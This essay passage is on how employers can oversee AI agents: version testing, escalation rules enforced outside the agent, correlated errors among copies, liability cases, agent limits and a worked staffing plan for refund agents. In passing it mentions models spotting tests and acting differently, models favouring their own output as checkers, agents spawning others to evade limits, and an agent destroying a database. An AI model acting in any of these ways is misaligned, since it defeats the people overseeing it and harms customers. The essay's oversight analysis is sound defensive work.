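The comparison between the old and new versions should cover individual cases as well as totals. Suppose the old version got 20 cases wrong, and the new one corrects 15 of those errors but makes 10 new ones. The new version makes only 15 errors, but it is not an improvement if one of the new errors is sending money to a stranger.

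Testing with real past cases makes it harder, but not impossible, for a model to recognize the test and behave differently, so the employer should also audit a random sample of live work. A return to closer supervision would also be sensible for the first few hundred cases after each new version.

### Hard cases that look easy

Sending easy cases to subordinates and hard ones to supervisors works only if someone can tell them apart. The American College of Physicians argues that prescription renewals are often more complex than they look, because a routine request may be the first sign that a patient is getting worse. Similarly, in the veterans' emergency departments, nurse practitioners' extra preventable hospitalizations came mainly from simpler cases.

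Human subordinates also misjudge difficulty, but a manager can talk to them about it. Baum and colleagues point out that employees learn an organization's reasons through training and conversation, and that a manager can ask whether they understand why something matters. An AI agent can answer that question fluently, but its answer doesn't guarantee how it will act afterwards.

The usual solution is to have something other than the agent decide when to escalate. Utah does this partly through its drug list, which applies no matter how confident the system is. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate software that checks each action against written rules, so that the agent cannot suppress or avoid an escalation.

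This helps only with dangers that somebody thought to write down and the software can detect. Blycha and colleagues give the example of an agent that sets prices. Neither a spending limit nor a list of approved customers would stop it from misleading those customers about the price. Similarly, a screening question about bleeding won't help a patient who hasn't noticed any. Random audits of cases that looked easy are therefore still necessary.

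### Twenty copies of one mistake

Suppose 5% of clerks would misread a shop's rewritten refund policy. If the shop has 20 clerks, on average one will misread it, and the chance that all 20 do is practically zero. If the shop instead has 20 copies of one AI agent, and we assume they all read the policy the same way, there is a 5% chance that all of them misread it and a 95% chance that none do.

The average number of mistaken readers is the same in both shops. But the shop with clerks has a small, steady problem that a colleague may notice, while the shop with agents has either no problem or a very large one, so an error rate from an ordinary month may not include any of the bad days.

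Copies are also poor checks on each other. If three independent checks each miss 10% of bad actions, only one bad action in 1,000 gets past all three. If they share a blind spot, as many as one in 10 could get past. Blycha and colleagues cite research in which language models recognized their own output and rated it more favorably than other models' output. They recommend using different models and different kinds of check, with some of the checks run by other organizations.

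Shared errors are easier to correct, however. If a clerk misreads a policy, the manager has to find out which clerk it was and who else did the same. An employer who finds the error in one agent can correct all 20 at once, and can suspend them all in seconds while it investigates. The agents' logs then show which customers were affected, if the software records every action and the agents can't edit the record.

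### What replaces a license

An anesthesiologist who neglects patients can lose their license and career and be held liable in court. An AI agent can't be punished in these ways, so the threat of penalties has to apply to the people and companies that deploy it.

Courts have begun to apply it. In a 2024 case that Blycha and colleagues cite, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In a US case the same year, a court allowed a claim to proceed that a vendor of AI software for screening job applicants had acted as the employer's agent. Liability may therefore extend to the vendor as well as the business that uses the software.

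In Utah, patients keep their right to sue Doctronic. But the company's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the damages limit for prescription renewals. Without these changes, the company could have gained a doctor's authority while bearing little of the liability.

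Under the agreement, Utah also promised not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that the system authorized, if the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. This is fair to a doctor who never saw the case, but it leaves the company as the main party with a reason to be careful.

Insurers could also demand logs and limits, because they have to pay for an AI's mistakes. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. However, Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, says courts have not yet worked out who is liable, which makes such a policy hard to price.

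Baum and colleagues argue that the person who sets an agent's rules should answer for what it does, even when that person is not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. This seems right for a manager who decides how many agents to run. It would be unfair to an employee who is told to watch 50 agents and has no power to stop any of them.

Utah is also considering whether an AI system could receive something like a physician's license after a "digital residency" under state monitoring. The state would have to decide whether the license covered a product or only one version of it. If it covered the product, the company could replace the model that passed with one nobody had examined.

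### Checking work beyond the supervisor's skill

A person who supervises AI agents may not be able to do the agents' work at all, whereas a senior surgeon can usually do the operation that a resident is learning. Supervisors who can't do the work will become more common as the agents improve.

Checking work is often easier than doing it. A bookkeeper can confirm that an agent's accounts balance without knowing how to write the software that produced them, and a computer can check a formal proof that few people could have found. Tomašev and colleagues therefore treat the ease of checking a task as a reason to delegate it. Blycha and colleagues cite research finding that human oversight is hardest to scale where work is easy to do but hard to verify, such as writing a plausible market forecast.

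A checkable result also doesn't make the agent's conduct acceptable. PocketOS could have confirmed that the key mismatch was fixed even though its database was gone. When nobody on the staff can judge the work, adding a supervisor who can't recognize mistakes only makes the arrangement look safer. The employer can instead pay an outside expert to examine a sample, restrict the agents to advice, or not delegate the work.

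### Where to set the limit

In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) argues that a human can stay in the loop only with a small group of agents, "perhaps fewer than ten", and that large swarms should be outlawed. That figure is close to some of the earlier evidence. People did best with four to six robots in one maze experiment, and a supervisor with eight agents was busy more than 70% of the time in the queue model.

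A small fixed limit on the number of agents is easy to understand, and an inspector can enforce it without trusting a company's error data. But ten agents that summarize articles may need almost no supervision, while one agent with access to a production database can ruin a company. A company could also evade the limit by having each of nine agents start a hundred others, unless the rule counts every agent that can act.

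A limit based on risk and request rate avoids the first problem. The employer estimates how many minutes of attention each agent needs and keeps enough people on duty to provide it. This requires reliable records, and it rewards a company for building agents that ask less often, whether or not they need less help. Such a limit is safe only if people also audit the cases that agents didn't escalate.

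AI supervisors could also check agents' work and pass only the important cases to a person. Blycha and colleagues would train one on a responsible person's past decisions and let it refuse an action, restrict an agent or ask for human approval. It could never permit something the written rules forbid, so it might mistakenly miss a bad action or block a good one, but it couldn't give an agent new powers. This restriction is sensible, though an AI supervisor that misses the same things as the agents would still give people false confidence.

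Blycha and colleagues also want to build legal limits into the software. A registry would link each agent to a legally responsible person or company. Software would check each action against the contract and the law before it was taken, then allow it, refuse it, forward it or send it to a human. They compare this to an investor setting buy and sell prices for shares in advance. If agents escalated too often, the software would restrict what they could do or require a second approver. An agent started by another agent would inherit that agent's limits.

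This would let one person govern far more actions than anyone could approve individually. But someone still has to translate vague legal duties into rules that software can apply, and an error in that translation would affect every action. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't guarantee the quality of a person's review, and they list testing among the open questions.

These approaches can work together. Built-in limits suit harms that an employer can define precisely, such as paying the wrong account. The request rate is the best basis for deciding how many people to have on duty. An employer that has no records of its own yet can reasonably start with a small fixed limit.

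### A rule for 20 refund agents

Suppose an online shop uses 20 AI agents to handle refunds. Each deals with 12 requests an hour, for a total of 240 an hour, or 1,920 in an eight-hour day. The average refund is $40. All figures in this example are made up.

The shop first decides what the agents may do:

| An agent decides alone | A person approves first | No agent may do it |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds up to $100, within 30 days of delivery | Refunds over $100 and up to $500, or after 30 days | Refunds over $500 |
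| Payment to the original card | A customer's third refund in 90 days | Payment to any other account |
| Refusals under a clear written rule | Refusals that the customer disputes | Changes to addresses or to the refund rules |
| Questions about a refund's progress | Any mention of injury, fraud or legal action | Use of a password or key it was not given |

The payment system enforces the amounts, dates and destinations, so a confused or manipulated agent can't override them. The $100 limit applies to the total for each order, so an agent can't split a larger refund into parts.

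Next, the shop works out how much supervision this requires. Suppose 5% of requests need approval, and each approval takes 3 minutes. Each hour, a supervisor also audits five of the other decisions, including refusals, spending 2 minutes on each.

| Work in an average hour | Cases | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 12 | 36 |
| Audits | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 17 | 46 |

One person would be busy 77% of the time, above the 70% at which performance fell in several studies. At 70%, one person could support 18 agents, so the shop needs two people on duty. If requests arrive at random and approvals take priority over audits, a second person cuts the average wait for approval from about 4.5 minutes to 18 seconds. When one of the two takes a break, the shop could reduce its active agents to ten.

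The shop should start with fewer than 20 agents. It could run two and have a person approve each decision before any money moves. At one minute per decision, approvals would take 24 minutes an hour, and the agents would reach 250 decisions in a little over ten hours. If none of these is seriously wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, as in Utah's first phase. With all 20 agents running, that rate would mean up to 23 bad decisions a day and, at no more than $100 each, a loss of up to $2,300. A shop might accept that risk while it gathers more evidence, but a doctor renewing blood thinners should not accept the same error rate.

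The rule also has to work when requests surge. Suppose a courier loses a truck and 300 customers ask for refunds that need approval. The two supervisors can together handle 40 approvals an hour and already receive 12 an hour, so approving the refunds one by one would take almost 11 hours. The software should group the requests so that a supervisor can confirm the loss once and approve them all. It should not pay the refunds until a supervisor approves them, because a late refund does less harm than hundreds of wrong ones.

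An error that the agents share is harder to detect. Suppose 24 requests an hour include a photograph of damaged goods, and the agents normally accept half of them. A new version accepts them all, including 12 an hour that it should refuse. None of these refunds exceeds a payment limit, and the extra $480 an hour is small compared with the shop's usual refunds. The random audit would take almost four hours on average to find a bad refund, and by then the agents would have paid about 45 of them. An alarm on the share of damage claims that agents accept could catch the change within an hour. Testing the new version on past claims could catch it before the version reaches customers.

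Once the alarm sounds, a supervisor should be able to suspend damage claims without stopping all refunds. Handling those 24 claims an hour by hand, at 3 minutes each, would take 72 minutes of staff time, which is nearly all the time the two supervisors have left. The shop should therefore keep the previous version ready to take over.

One named manager should be responsible for the scope, the staffing and any change to either. The people on duty answer for the decisions they make, but not for decisions they had no time to see because of the staffing rule.

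The shop could later let one person support 30 agents if the agents sent only 2.5% of requests for approval. But the rate might also fall because the agents had stopped recognizing fraud or injury claims. Before adding agents, the manager should plant test requests that call for human approval, and check both that the agents escalate them and that the people on duty make the right decision.
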